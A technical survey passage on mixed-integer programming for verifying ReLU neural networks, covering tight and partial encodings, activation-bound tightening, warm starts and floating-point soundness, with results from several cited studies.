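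The tight formulation can also be written with extra variables instead of extra inequalities. According to Sosnin and Tsay (2024), in *Scaling Mixed-Integer Programming for Certification of Neural Network Controllers Using Bounds Tightening*, each neuron then needs extra variables and constraints in proportion to its number of inputs, and the larger program can take longer to solve despite its tighter relaxation. Tsay and colleagues had earlier proposed a compromise that divides a neuron's weighted sum into P parts and applies the tight formulation to the parts. The relaxation matches that of the big-M encoding when P = 1 and that of the full tight formulation when each input has its own part.

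Sosnin and Tsay measured this trade-off on 100 small control networks with six layers of ten neurons. They used each relaxation to compute activation bounds and compared the resulting width of the output bounds. The width averaged 33.4 with one part, which took 0.67 seconds to compute, 27.6 with two parts (2.10 seconds) and 26.5 with four (3.35 seconds). Exact bounds gave an average width of 22.8 and took 5.47 seconds. Most of the improvement from partitioning came from going from one part to two, and the exact calculation was also practical on networks this small.

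Botoeva and colleagues proposed another kind of constraint, which links the states of different ReLUs. If x₁ in the example ranged only from 0.1 to 1, both ReLUs would still be unstable, but a + b = 2x₁ would always be positive, so they could never both be inactive. The constraint δₐ + δ_b ≥ 1 rules out that combination, leaving three of the four. It would not lower the root bound of 4.62, because the relaxed solution has δₐ = 1 and already satisfies it. Such constraints help further down the tree, where fixing one ReLU fixes others without branching on them.

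### When a ReLU needs no binary variable

Some unstable ReLUs do not need a binary variable. One example is a ReLU in the last hidden layer with input v and output y. Apart from the ReLU's own constraints, y appears only in the objective, with weight w. If the solver is maximising and w is negative, it makes y as small as the constraints allow. The only lower bounds on y are y ≥ 0 and y ≥ v, so y equals max(0, v), which is the correct output.

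If w is positive, the solver increases y instead, so the encoding requires the upper inequalities, and with them the binary variable, to keep y from exceeding the true output. In a minimisation, the cases for positive and negative w are reversed.

Xu and colleagues reach the same result through absolute values. They write ReLU(v) as (v + |v|)/2 and replace v by t − u and |v| by t + u, where t and u are at least 0. This is correct only if t or u is 0. When the objective penalises |v|, every optimal solution meets this condition, because if both were positive, subtracting the smaller from each would leave v unchanged and improve the objective. They call the encoding SART, for Sign-Absolute Reformulation Theory.

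In the example, both output weights are positive, so the lower bound on z needs no binary variables. This is why the LP relaxation gave the exact minimum of 0. The upper bound needs binary variables for both a and b, so the encoding doesn't help with the property z ≤ 4.5. If the weight of b were −1 instead of 1, the upper bound would need a binary variable only for a, and the lower bound only for b.

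Each ReLU in the last hidden layer with a nonzero weight to an output needs no binary variable in exactly one of two problems, minimising that output or maximising it. Computing both bounds therefore takes half as many binary variables for these ReLUs as the standard encoding. Computing only one bound may eliminate all of them or none. A robustness query minimises the margin, so the reduction depends on how many of these ReLUs have a positive weight in the margin.

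Removing a harmless ReLU's binary variable gives the solver fewer variables it might branch on, but it does not tighten the relaxation. The ReLU was already correct in the LP relaxation, so the root bound stays the same as long as the program keeps LB ≤ v ≤ UB as constraints.

In earlier layers, y feeds into the weighted sums of later neurons, so making it either too large or too small may improve the objective. Xu and colleagues conclude that intermediate layers still need one binary variable per unstable ReLU, assuming P ≠ NP. This holds in general but not for every network. If all weights after the first hidden layer are positive, minimising the output favours the smallest allowed value of every y, and the program needs no binary variables.

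They also derive that the worst-case number of cases is smallest when harmful weights divide evenly between the two directions. With 20 unstable ReLUs in the last layer, an even split gives at most 2¹⁰ + 2¹⁰ = 2,048 cases for the two bounds together, while 20 weights of the same sign give at most 2²⁰ + 1, about a million. They have no experimental evidence that networks with balanced signs are easier to verify.

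### LayerABS: repeating the saving in every layer

A saving in the last layer alone would help little in a deep network. Xu and colleagues extend it to earlier layers by also using the encoding to compute activation bounds. To bound a neuron in layer 4, the verifier needs only the layers before it. In that smaller program, the ReLUs of layer 3 feed the objective directly, so the verifier can drop about half of their binary variables. It does this for each layer in turn, and whenever a new bound shows that a ReLU is stable, it drops that ReLU's binary variable from later programs too.

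The LayerABS verifier has three stages. The first uses DeepPoly, a form of bound propagation, and has no binary variables. If this doesn't prove the property, the second stage encodes the last two layers exactly and keeps the first stage's linear constraints for the earlier layers. The third stage encodes every layer exactly and is the only one that can report a violation.

Xu and colleagues tested it on 100 correctly classified MNIST images for each of six fully connected networks, with a limit of 2,000 seconds. They compared it with MIPVerify, with Marabou, a successor to Reluplex, and with β-CROWN, a branch-and-bound verifier that they ran on a GPU. The table shows the number of time-outs per 100 images and then the mean time, including time-outs.

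| Layers × neurons | LayerABS | MIPVerify | Marabou | β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 50 | 13 (396 s) | 20 (600 s) | 48 (1,004 s) | 53 (1,047 s) |
| 5 × 80 | 17 (449 s) | 30 (807 s) | 54 (1,159 s) | 51 (1,046 s) |
| 6 × 100 | 17 (440 s) | 34 (925 s) | 58 (1,214 s) | 49 (990 s) |
| 9 × 100 | 16 (459 s) | 33 (964 s) | 69 (1,385 s) | 55 (1,111 s) |
| 10 × 80 | 10 (282 s) | 23 (675 s) | 55 (1,103 s) | 42 (845 s) |
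| 9 × 200 | 25 (777 s) | 47 (1,199 s) | 60 (1,203 s) | 41 (830 s) |

The paper's headline reductions in time-outs, of up to 22%, 53% and 40% against the three baselines, are percentage points.

The comparison with β-CROWN needs some caution because β-CROWN reported no violations on any of the six networks, while LayerABS found 12 on the smallest one alone. A short adversarial attack before the search, which many verifiers run by default, would probably have found some of those violations.

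Most of LayerABS's improvement over MIPVerify comes from its staged design rather than from SART's sign argument. Xu and colleagues also ran LayerABS with the standard encoding in place of SART. Over the 600 images, MIPVerify had 187 time-outs, LayerABS with the standard encoding had 105, and LayerABS with SART had 98. The staged design accounts for 82 of the 89 time-outs avoided, and SART for the other 7. SART lowered mean times by 2.8% to 8.6%, or by 6.9% to 27.3% excluding time-outs and images that DeepPoly had already proved.

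The SART encoding makes more difference when every layer is exact from the start. Over ten networks and 1,000 images, it reduced time-outs from 371 to 345. On seven hard instances that Xu and colleagues reran with a 20,000-second limit, it was 1.3 to 2.6 times faster. But they write the standard encoding with a single constant M, the looser form that Tjeng and colleagues had replaced, so it is unclear how much SART would gain over an encoding with separate bounds.

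The full program contributed little on larger networks. On the four networks with at least 600 ReLUs, the second stage proved 185 images and timed out on 50. Only 24 images reached the third stage, which decided 6 of them.

An incomplete version of LayerABS proved even more images robust on the four large networks. It omits the third stage, encodes the last three layers exactly instead of two, and limits the MILP solver to 30 seconds. On the 9 × 200 network it proved 86 images robust in a mean of 603 seconds, while the complete version proved 75 in 777 seconds. On the other three large networks it proved one or two more in about half the time, but on the smallest network it proved one fewer. Because the two versions differ in several ways, the solver limit alone may not explain the result. A plausible reason is that the complete version can spend most of its 2,000 seconds computing exact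 bounds for a few difficult neurons when slightly looser valid bounds would have been enough.

### Reusing work across queries

Verifying a network usually means running similar queries on many images, which repeats much of the work. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen built BaVerLy, a complete verifier based on MIPVerify, to share this work across images. BaVerLy groups images of the same class that activate similar sets of ReLUs. It computes activation bounds for each image separately up to some intermediate layer, then solves one program for the whole group from that layer on.

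At the layer where the images join, the program has one extra binary variable per image, and exactly one of these must be 1. The values in that layer must then lie within the bounds of the chosen image. If the solver finds no violation, every image in the group is robust. If it finds one, the variable that equals 1 identifies the image. The bounds at the joining layer are looser than the exact set of values, so the violation may be spurious, and BaVerLy therefore runs MIPVerify on that image alone. It then sets the image's variable to 0 and continues with the rest of the group.

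Grouping images keeps the verification exact, and Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen report the same verdicts from both tools. On 20 sets of 100 images, each from a single class, BaVerLy was 1.4 to 4.1 times faster than MIPVerify, with a mean of 2.3. The largest speed-up was on an MNIST network with five layers of 100 ReLUs, where the time for a set with 96 robust images fell from 23.6 to 5.8 hours. For another class, with 79 robust images out of 90 correctly classified, the speed-up was only 1.5, because each suspected violation requires a separate run. Grouping therefore helps most when the network is robust on nearly all the images.

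A more general form of reuse is the warm start, in which a solver begins from the search tree and cuts of an earlier query. It works best when only the right-hand sides of the constraints change, because the multipliers that prove each node's LP bound remain valid. Every closed node of the old tree then gives a bound for the new problem without new search. If coefficients on the left-hand side change too, the solver can keep the old tree's branching but has to recompute the bounds.

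Although ε itself appears only on the right-hand side, changing it can also change the coefficients of δ in the big-M inequalities. Those coefficients come from the activation bounds LB and UB, which depend on ε. Old activation bounds are safe for a smaller region but not for a larger one. Suppose a solver has closed the example by splitting on b, and the input range then grows from ±1 to ±1.2. If UB stays at 2, the program excludes a = 2.4. The reused tree then gives a bound of 4.4 and appears to prove z ≤ 4.5, although the network can now reach 4.8.

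In *Exploring Solver-Level Warmstarting for Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested warm starts on three MNIST networks, using the open-source solver SYMPHONY with a one-hour limit.

| Earlier query → new query | Mean time without warm start | Mean time with warm start |
|---|---|---|
| Robust → robust at larger ε (three networks) | 503 to 730 s | 16 to 83 s |
| Other image, same ε (three networks) | 1,333 to 1,804 s | 65 to 295 s |
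| Other network, same image and ε | 978 s | 350 s |
| Violated → violated at smaller ε (one network) | 142 s | 731 s |

With warm starts, the solver also solved all 191 selected queries that had timed out at a different ε. In the last row, warm starts slowed 116 of 120 queries. The solver needs only one bad input to show a violation, and an old tree full of closed nodes doesn't help it find one. Across networks, warm starts sped up 54 of 133 queries and slowed 43.

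The paper's closing totals are 300 rescued time-outs and 301 slower runs out of 1,128, but its results by category add up to 255 rescued time-outs and 212 slower runs out of 2,455. More importantly, Bosman and colleagues say that their baseline, which used no bound propagation or attacks, is not state of the art. They chose SYMPHONY because its reuse is documented. Reuse can save less search when a solver starts from tight bounds, so the reductions of 80% to 97% probably would not carry over to a leading verifier.

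### What "exact" means in floating-point arithmetic

The MILP encoding is exact for real numbers, but solvers use rounded numbers and accept small errors. A typical solver accepts a binary variable δ as an integer if it is within about 10⁻⁵ of 0 or 1. A δ of 10⁻⁵ allows an inactive ReLU to output 0.00002 when UB = 2, which is harmless, but 10 when UB = 1,000,000. Tight activation bounds therefore improve numerical reliability as well as speed, a benefit that Tjeng and colleagues also claim for their formulation.

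An error of this kind enlarges the set of solutions, so it can produce a false violation, which the verifier can detect by running the network on the input. Errors that remove solutions are more serious because they can produce false proofs. For example, rounding may lead the solver to discard a node that contains a real violation. A default stopping rule can also lead to a false proof, because many solvers report "optimal" once the MIP gap is below 0.01%, when the dual bound may still be beyond the property's limit.

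Converting files between tools can also introduce errors. The pipeline of Bosman and colleagues replaces some constraints with big-M inequalities so that SYMPHONY can read its input files, and it sets M to 100 where a file gives no upper limit for a variable. If that variable can exceed 100, the program excludes part of the network's behaviour.

The deployed network also rounds. For example, a network might compute ReLU(x + 10¹⁷) − 10¹⁷ for x between −1 and 1. In exact arithmetic the output is x. In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, neighbouring numbers around 10¹⁷ are 16 apart, so adding x changes nothing and the output is always 0. A verifier that models the network with real numbers would therefore get a different output from the deployed program for every x except 0. Someone could hide such a component in a flawed network to make it pass verification.

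A verifier can reduce the risk by requiring the dual bound to clear the limit by more than the solver's tolerances. This requirement doesn't change the result for the two-neuron network, which has a margin of 0.5. But an ordinary MILP solver can't give a reliable proof for a query whose true margin is 10⁻⁷, however long it runs.

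## How much effort to spend on activation bounds before the main solve

The full MILP is exact with any valid activation bounds, but loose bounds weaken the relaxation and leave more ReLUs unstable, which lengthens the search. *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026) describes how loose bounds make the over-approximation grow with each layer, because each layer's bounds depend on the previous layer's.

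Bound tightening solves auxiliary problems before the main solve to narrow the activation bounds. It is worthwhile if it shortens the main solve by more time than the auxiliary problems take.

Suppose that z in the two-neuron example feeds another ReLU, whose input is c = z − 4.5. This ReLU is always inactive because z never exceeds 4. Interval arithmetic gives c an upper bound of 1.5 and the LP relaxation gives 0.5, so neither proves that the ReLU is inactive. The exact maximum is −0.5, so computing it removes the binary variable. If c were z − 5.5, the LP relaxation would be enough. If c were z − 3, the ReLU would be unstable, meaning it could be active or inactive, and no method could remove its binary variable, although a tighter method would still lower the upper bound on c.

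### From interval arithmetic to two MILPs per neuron

Interval arithmetic needs only one pass through the network. When each input has its own fixed range, its bounds are exact for the first hidden layer, so slower methods help only from the second layer onward.

Bound propagation carries linear inequalities instead of numbers through the layers. It replaces each unstable ReLU with one upper line, the cap of the triangle, and one lower line y ≥ αv, where α can be any number from 0 to 1. Substituting these lines backwards, layer by layer, bounds a neuron by a linear function of the network's inputs. In the example, the upper lines give z ≤ 5, the same as the LP relaxation. The lower bound depends on α. Setting α = 1 for both ReLUs gives z ≥ 2a + b = 3x₁ + x₂, which can be as low as −4, while setting α = 0 gives z ≥ 0, the true minimum. CROWN chooses each α by a fixed rule, and α-CROWN adjusts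 them by gradient descent. Sosnin and Tsay note that α-CROWN, run to convergence, reaches the same bounds as linear programming on the big-M relaxation.

LP tightening minimises and maximises each neuron's input over the LP relaxation of the layers before it. A network with n hidden ReLUs therefore needs up to 2n linear programs. The verifier handles the layers in order and uses each layer's new bounds in the linear programs for the next, as *DCEmbed* (2026) sets out. Neurons in the same layer don't depend on one another, so the verifier can solve their linear programs in parallel.

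MILP tightening minimizes and maximizes each neuron's pre-activation, using binary variables for the unstable ReLUs in earlier layers. Solving these problems to optimality gives exact bounds, but for neurons near the output each one can be almost as hard as the main problem. Verifiers therefore usually set a time limit and keep the dual bound reached by then. The search starts from the LP relaxation, so once the solver finishes that first linear program, the dual bound is at least as tight as the LP bound.

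Sosnin and Tsay measured all of these on their 100 control networks with six layers of ten neurons.

| Method | Mean width of output bounds | Mean time |
|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 130.3 | 0.04 s |
| CROWN | 51.6 | 0.02 s |
| α-CROWN, 20 steps | 36.5 | 2.89 s |
| Two LPs per neuron | 33.4 | 0.67 s |
| Two MILPs per neuron | 22.8 | 5.47 s |

On networks this small, α-CROWN took longer than the linear programs, and its bounds were still slightly looser after 20 steps. It is better suited to larger networks because it can use a GPU.

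A verifier can use different methods for different neurons. MIPVerify solves linear programs only for neurons that interval arithmetic leaves unstable, and by the same rule a verifier could then solve a MILP only for neurons that are still unstable after the linear programs.

### Exact up to a layer

*ReLU networks as surrogate models in mixed-integer linear programs* (Grimstad and Andersson, 2019) studies networks that stand in for a complicated function inside a larger optimisation problem. It compares three forms of MILP bound tightening. All three model the layers before the neuron being bounded exactly, but one drops the later layers, one relaxes them and one models them exactly too.

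If nothing constrains the network's output, the bounds are the same whether the later layers are kept exact, relaxed, or dropped. Any values the earlier layers can produce can be passed through the later ones, so the later layers rule nothing out, and dropping them takes the least computation. A constraint on the output can rule out some values in earlier layers. On ten random networks with 50 hidden ReLUs, Grimstad and Andersson narrowed the allowed output from the range −1 to 1 to just 0. With every layer exact, the average width of the bounds fell by 24%. It fell by less than 2% when the later layers were relaxed or when linear programs were used throughout.

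A verification query has an output constraint of this kind if the verifier looks only for violating inputs. In the original example, this adds z ≥ 4.5. The relaxation allows z to be at most 3 + 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂, so the only inputs left are those with 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ ≥ 1.5. They form a triangle with corners (1, 0), (1, 1) and (⅔, 1). On this triangle a lies between 1 and 2, so its ReLU is active, and b lies between −⅓ and 1. Relaxing b's ReLU again with the new bounds gives

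z ≤ 2a + (3b + 1)/4 = 2.75x₁ + 1.25x₂ + 0.25 ≤ 4.25.

So no input can reach 4.5, and linear programming has proved the property without binary variables. The results on random networks suggest that it rarely works this well. The new bounds also hold only for inputs that violate this property, so the verifier can't reuse them for another property.

Grimstad and Andersson then measured total time, including tightening. They minimised the output of one network while holding the output of a second network at a fixed value. Each tightening MILP had a limit of one second, and each problem a limit of 600 seconds in total. The table shows each method's mean total time and, if it failed on any of the five problems, the number it solved.

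| Inputs | ReLUs in both networks | Interval arithmetic | LP | MILP, later layers dropped | MILP, all layers exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 120 | 0.5 s | 0.6 s | 4.0 s | 36.9 s |
| 4 | 140 | 3.6 s | 2.1 s | 8.9 s | 84.8 s |
| 5 | 220 | 204 s (4) | 140 s (4) | 109 s | 320 s |
| 6 | 320 | 433 s (2) | 301 s (3) | 274 s | 542 s (3) |

The best method takes longer as the networks grow. On networks with six inputs, exact tightening without the later layers took 196 seconds and was the only method that solved all five problems. Keeping every layer exact took 473 seconds and left too little time for the main solve.

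The largest test was an oil production problem with ten networks and 536 binary variables. In the version with two hidden layers per network, the solver didn't finish within an hour using interval or LP bounds. With exact tightening in every layer, computing the bounds took 613 seconds and the main solve took 20 seconds. In the deeper version, only exact tightening in every layer led to a solution, with 10,161 seconds for tightening and 5 seconds for the main solve. Limiting each MILP to 60 seconds reduced tightening to 3,543 seconds but raised the main solve to 57 seconds. These results may not carry over to robustness queries, because the problem fixes the outputs of two of the networks, which favours exact tightening in every layer.

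Tighter bounds didn't always help. On the shallower version, the solver finished when given bounds from the variant that drops the later layers. With bounds from the variant that relaxes those layers, which should be at least as tight, it was still 15.5% from optimality after an hour. This probably happened because changing the bounds also changes the solver's branching decisions, but a single run can't separate that effect from the effect of tightness.

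### Rolling windows

Exact tightening becomes harder with depth because each problem contains every earlier layer. *Bound Tightening using Rolling-Horizon Decomposition for Neural Network Verification* (Zhao, Hijazi and colleagues, 2024) limits each problem to a window of consecutive layers. Every unstable ReLU in the window keeps its binary variable, and only the bounds from earlier windows constrain the window's inputs. The window then moves one layer towards the output.

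The bounds are valid but ignore any dependence between neurons that comes from layers outside the window. Take the neuron c = z − 4.5. If the window begins after the first two ReLUs, their outputs are constrained only to lie between 0 and 2 each, which gives c ≤ 1.5, the same bound as interval arithmetic. Extending the window back to x₁ and x₂ gives the exact upper bound, −0.5.

Zhao and colleagues also stop a MILP as soon as its dual bound shows that the ReLU is stable, or after 30 seconds if that comes first. Stopping at stability saves time and loses little precision, because a stable ReLU already has an exact linear equation. But for an active ReLU, a tighter upper bound could still help a later window that starts at its layer.

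They tested the method on 85 queries from the VNN-COMP benchmark of fully connected MNIST networks, which have two, four or six hidden layers of 256 ReLUs. Each query had 20 minutes in total. The first column shows the number of ReLUs that remained unstable, out of an average of 756 after the first hidden layer.

| Bounds from | Still unstable | Queries solved | Tightening | Main solve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
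| Interval arithmetic | 634 | 37 | 4 s | 709 s |
| CROWN | 302 | 62 | 4 s | 346 s |
| α-CROWN | 269 | 61 | 5 s | 341 s |
| MILP, all earlier layers | 102 | 79 | 121 s | 81 s |
| MILP, rolling window | 102 | 80 | 90 s | 65 s |

MILP tightening left fewer than half as many unstable ReLUs as α-CROWN, and the total time fell from 346 to 155 seconds. With short time budgets, however, the fast bounds solved more queries because MILP tightening was still running.

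The rolling window itself added little here, partly because the windows were so long. They spanned two, three or five layers, depending on the network, so they left out at most one earlier layer, and only when tightening the last hidden layer of the deeper networks. On the shallowest networks, the rolling-window and full methods are identical. Zhao and colleagues also tried a window of two layers on a single query for a network with four hidden layers, and it stabilised no ReLUs in the third and fourth hidden layers. A window of three layers stabilised almost as many as the full method.

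Sosnin and Tsay's results also show the risk of short windows. On their six-layer networks, a window of one layer gave about the same output width as linear programs over the whole network (33.1 and 33.4). But when they chained four copies of the network to follow a controlled system over four time steps, the average relative gap between the relaxed and exact optima was about 67,000% with one-layer windows, 5,000% with the linear programs and 40% with exact bounds.

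Zhao and colleagues' running times depend heavily on hardware. They used 512 processor threads, two for each neuron in a layer. If all were busy for the full 90 seconds, the same tightening on 32 threads would take 24 minutes, longer than the limit for the whole query. They also had no linear programming baseline, so the table doesn't show how much of the improvement over α-CROWN needed binary variables.

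Limiting the number of binary variables inside each window makes the amount of computation easier to control. *Efficient Global Robustness Certification of Neural Networks via Interleaving Twin-Network Encoding* (2022) does this by keeping only a chosen number of neurons exact in each subnetwork. The number of MILPs then grows linearly with the number of neurons, and the exponential part of the computation depends only on how many neurons the user keeps exact.

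### LP bounds against exact bounds

Badilla and colleagues made the most direct comparison of LP and MILP tightening. They trained 96 fully connected MNIST networks, covering four architectures, two types of regularisation, three regularisation strengths and four pruning thresholds. For every neuron, they computed LP bounds and MILP bounds with a limit of one hour per bound. They also computed "naive" bounds, which are looser than interval arithmetic because they use one number for a whole layer. That number is the largest absolute row sum of the weights times the largest upper bound in the previous layer, plus the largest constant.

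The LP and MILP bounds on the last layer were generally close. In the worst case, on a network with ten layers of 100 neurons, the LP bound was twice the MILP bound. The relative difference grew exponentially from layer to layer. The LPs were faster in all settings, and their running time varied less between networks. Heavier pruning and stronger regularisation shortened the MILP runs more than the LP runs.

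They then took one network of each architecture and ten images, one per digit, and searched for a misclassified input that differed from the original image by at most 0.18 at each pixel. On the shallower networks, the solver got within 1% of the optimum with all three types of bounds, even the naive ones. On the network with two layers of 800 neurons, it got within 1% on more instances with LP bounds than with MILP bounds. MILP bounds did best on the deepest networks. Badilla and colleagues recommend LP bounds as a general rule, which seems reasonable, although ten images per network are too few to settle close comparisons.

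In this experiment, Badilla and colleagues computed the bounds once per network, before they chose the images, and they don't state the input range in numbers. If it was the full pixel range from 0 to 1, the bounds are valid for any image but loose for each one. A change of up to 0.18 leaves each pixel a range of at most 0.36, and plain interval arithmetic on this smaller region would make the first layer's bounds at least 2.7 times narrower than exact bounds over all images. Given how much bounds for all images slowed the search of Tjeng and colleagues, for a single robustness query the choice of region can matter more than the choice between LP and MILP. The experiment is more relevant to someone who wants one set of bounds for many images.

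Plate, Hahn and colleagues (2025), in *An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks*, measured LP tightening on 1,080 networks with two inputs and up to ten hidden layers. The bounds were on average 54% as wide as those from interval arithmetic, and the share of stable neurons was 5.5 percentage points higher. On problems that the solver finished with both sets of bounds, solution times fell to 57% of those with interval arithmetic. But the solver finished only one more problem within the 300-second limit (912 instead of 911), so LP tightening mainly sped up problems that were already solvable.

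Plate and colleagues write that the time spent on MILP tightening quickly outweighs the time it saves later, but they didn't test this themselves. They mention that Badilla and colleagues, and Grimstad and Andersson, tried it. The claim fits Grimstad and Andersson's smaller problems, but on the larger ones MILP tightening was faster overall, even counting the time spent on tightening. Badilla and colleagues didn't subtract tightening time from the main solve time, so their results don't establish the claim either. Tightening with linear programs is still the common practice, and *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) also describes it as typical.

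Plate and colleagues also show that bound width alone is a poor guide to solution time. They rescaled the weights of 360 networks without changing what the networks compute. This reduced the average width to 39% of its original value, a larger reduction than LP tightening achieved, but it stabilised no ReLUs and reduced solution times only to 94% of the original. Rescaling shrinks a neuron's triangle relaxation but enlarges the neuron's outgoing weights by the same factor, so the relaxed output bound doesn't improve.

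Training had a much larger effect than tightening. Without regularisation, the solver finished 151 of 360 problems in 300 seconds. With regularisation that penalises large weights, it finished between 287 and 358, depending on the strength, though strong regularisation made some networks less accurate. Pruning can help for a similar reason. Lastruccio, Schulte and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning for Efficient Deterministic Global Optimization over Trained ReLU Neural Networks*, prove that setting weights to zero never widens the interval bounds if the other weights stay the same. Retraining afterwards can widen them again, although in their experiments the bounds stayed tighter overall. These options only help someone who can change the network, because a proof about the pruned network does not apply to the original.

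### Exact early layers, fast later layers

Some verifiers use MILPs only for the first few layers and then switch to faster methods. RefineZono, which Singh and colleagues introduced in 2019, is an early example. According to *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021), it computes bounds with MILPs for a user-chosen number of layers, then with linear programs for a further number, and with an abstract domain for the rest. An abstract domain represents the possible values of a layer by a simple geometric set and pushes that set through the network without calling a solver.

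If the final set stays within the limit, the property holds. If not, RefineZono can put all the bounds it has collected into a full MILP, which makes it complete. On an MNIST network with 150 neurons, it was faster than MIPVerify for changes of up to 0.03 per pixel. That network is small enough for exact search to be practical, so the result is weak evidence about larger ones.

Refined β-CROWN applies the same idea to branch and bound. It runs time-limited MILPs on neurons in the early layers and passes the bounds to β-CROWN, which splits unstable ReLUs into cases and bounds each case by propagation. The MILP solver never handles the whole network, and a time-out only makes the bounds somewhat looser. Liao and colleagues later compared their Hybrid MILP with Refined β-CROWN.

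Badilla and colleagues suggest the opposite order, with naive bounds in the first layers, linear programs in the middle and MILPs in the deepest layers. MILPs for early layers have few binary variables, so they solve quickly, and any improvement in the bounds carries forward to every later layer. But LP bounds are already close to exact there, so the improvement may be small. In deep layers, exact bounds improve more on LP bounds, but each MILP is much harder and may reach its time limit.

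Neither group compared the two orders. With a limit of a few seconds per MILP, starting with the early layers seems safer, because the solver is more likely to finish there. If the bounds will serve many queries and hours are available, the deeper layers are worth the effort too.

### When tightening pays

To describe the set of states a controlled system can reach, a verifier must solve the same program with many different objectives, and the same activation bounds are valid for all of them. If computing the bounds takes time T and each main solve takes time S, q solves take T + qS in total. Sosnin and Tsay's four-step controller problem provides values for T and S.

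| Bounds from | Tightening, deep | Main solve, deep | Solved, deep | Tightening, wide | Main solve, wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 0.03 s | 996 s | 76 | 0.03 s | 62.6 s |
| α-CROWN | 65 s | 572 s | 82 | 4.0 s | 49.7 s |
| LP, big-M | 9 s | 423 s | 86 | 3.6 s | 43.6 s |
| LP, four parts | 85 s | 272 s | 96 | 36 s | 29.6 s |
| MILP | 1,126 s | 6 s | 100 | 431 s | 7.8 s |

The deep networks have six layers of ten neurons and the wide ones have a single layer of 60. "Four parts" refers to the tighter formulation that divides each neuron's weighted sum. The solver finished all 100 problems on the wide networks with every set of bounds.

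For one query on a deep network, LP tightening with four parts has the lowest total, at 357 seconds, compared with 1,132 for MILP tightening. The totals cross at

q = (1,126 − 85) / (272 − 6) ≈ 3.9,

so exact bounds are faster from the fourth query. On the wide networks, they are faster only from the nineteenth. The times for the main solve average only the problems that every method finished. Since exact bounds also solved deep problems on which the others timed out, the real crossing point for deep networks is probably earlier.

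On a second task, which compares the network with the controller it imitates, tightening helped less. For the deep networks, the mean solve time was 1,238 seconds with bounds from interval arithmetic and 885 seconds with exact bounds. Sosnin and Tsay attribute the small effect to the encoding of the original controller, which takes up most of the solver's effort and isn't simplified by tighter bounds on the network. Exact tightening was still worth doing, since it took only 5.5 seconds on these networks.

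There are fewer chances to reuse activation bounds in robustness queries. With a ten-class classifier, the nine margins for an image share an input region and therefore a set of activation bounds, but a fast method often proves most of the margins, so only one or two may remain. Different images have different input regions. Bounds computed over a larger region that covers several of these regions are valid for each, but looser than bounds computed for each one separately.

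For one image, exact tightening is most useful on deep networks and on neurons whose LP bounds only just cross zero, since a small improvement to those bounds can remove a binary variable. A verifier can also check after each layer whether the LP relaxation of the output now proves the property. If it does, the verifier doesn't need the remaining bounds.

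## Encoding only some ReLUs exactly: partial MILP

Exact bounds on a deep neuron are hard to compute because the MILP contains a binary variable for every unstable ReLU in the earlier layers. A partial MILP still describes all the earlier layers but keeps binary variables for only a chosen set of ReLUs.

### The program and its guarantees

Let X be a set of unstable ReLUs. The partial MILP for X has the same variables and inequalities as the full MILP. For a ReLU in X, δ must be 0 or 1, and the ReLU is called opened. For any other unstable ReLU, δ may take any value from 0 to 1, so the program allows every point of its triangle. The partial MILP is the LP relaxation when X is empty and the full MILP when X contains every unstable ReLU.

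Suppose the verifier wants an upper bound on some neuron's value. Let M(X) be the program's maximum and M* the true maximum over the input region. If the activation bounds in the program are valid, the following holds for any X:

- M(X) ≥ M*, so the bound is sound. Running any input from the region through the network gives values that satisfy every inequality with each δ equal to 0 or 1. This point is feasible whichever ReLUs are in X.
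- Adding ReLUs to X never raises M(X). A larger set only requires more of the δ variables to be whole numbers, which can remove feasible points but can't add any.
- M(X) = M* when X contains every unstable ReLU, because every feasible point is then a computation of the network.

For a minimum, the inequalities are reversed.

Encoding a ReLU exactly may also leave the bound unchanged. In the two-neuron example, the LP relaxation gives z ≤ 5. The table shows the bound when the verifier encodes one of the two ReLUs exactly and keeps the triangle relaxation for the other.

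| Opened | Case | Bound on z in this case | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | a active | 2a + (b/2 + 1) = 1 + 2.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ | 5 |
| a | a inactive | b/2 + 1, with x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 | 2 |
| b | b active | (a + 2) + b = 2 + 2x₁ | 4 |
| b | b inactive | a + 2 = 2 + x₁ + x₂, with x₁ ≤ x₂ | 4 |

Encoding a exactly leaves the upper bound on z at 5, while encoding b exactly lowers it to 4, the true maximum. One binary variable is therefore enough to prove z ≤ 4.5, but only if the verifier uses it for b. The right choice also depends on the objective. The lower bound on z is already exact without any binary variables, so a verifier can encode different sets of ReLUs exactly when minimizing and maximizing the same neuron.

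These guarantees apply to the optimum of each program. A solver that stops early returns a dual bound, which can be looser with a larger X because the solver has more cases to search and may have covered a smaller share of them.

### When the solution is spurious

The solution of a partial MILP includes an input to the network. If the optimum crosses the property's limit, this input is a candidate counterexample, and running it through the network shows whether it is real. With only ReLU a opened, the solver returns x₁ = x₂ = 1 and z = 5. The network computes z = 4 on that input, which doesn't violate z ≤ 4.5. The candidate is spurious because the program lets the unopened ReLU output 1, while the same ReLU in the network outputs 0.

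A spurious candidate doesn't show that the property holds. Suppose the property is z ≤ 3.5, which is false, and the verifier has opened b. The program's maximum is 4, and every input with x₁ = 1 reaches it. If the solver returns x₁ = x₂ = 1, the network outputs 4, which refutes the property. If it returns x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1, the network outputs 2, which doesn't show whether any other input violates the property.

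In a partial MILP, unlike a full one, an incumbent can't refute a property on its own, because it may rely on an incorrect output from an unopened ReLU. But an incumbent beyond the limit does show that X is too small, because the program's optimum must then be beyond the limit too. More solving time won't prove the property with that set, so the verifier has to open other ReLUs or tighten the activation bounds.

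### Refining around a counterexample

A spurious candidate helps choose the next ReLU to encode exactly. If every relaxed ReLU had the correct output in the solver's solution, the solution would be a real computation of the network. So at least one relaxed ReLU must have a wrong output, and comparing the solver's values with the network's finds it. A verifier can add that ReLU to X, solve again and repeat. Each round adds at least one ReLU, so with k unstable ReLUs the loop reaches a proof or a real counterexample within k rounds after the first solve, provided the solver finishes each time.

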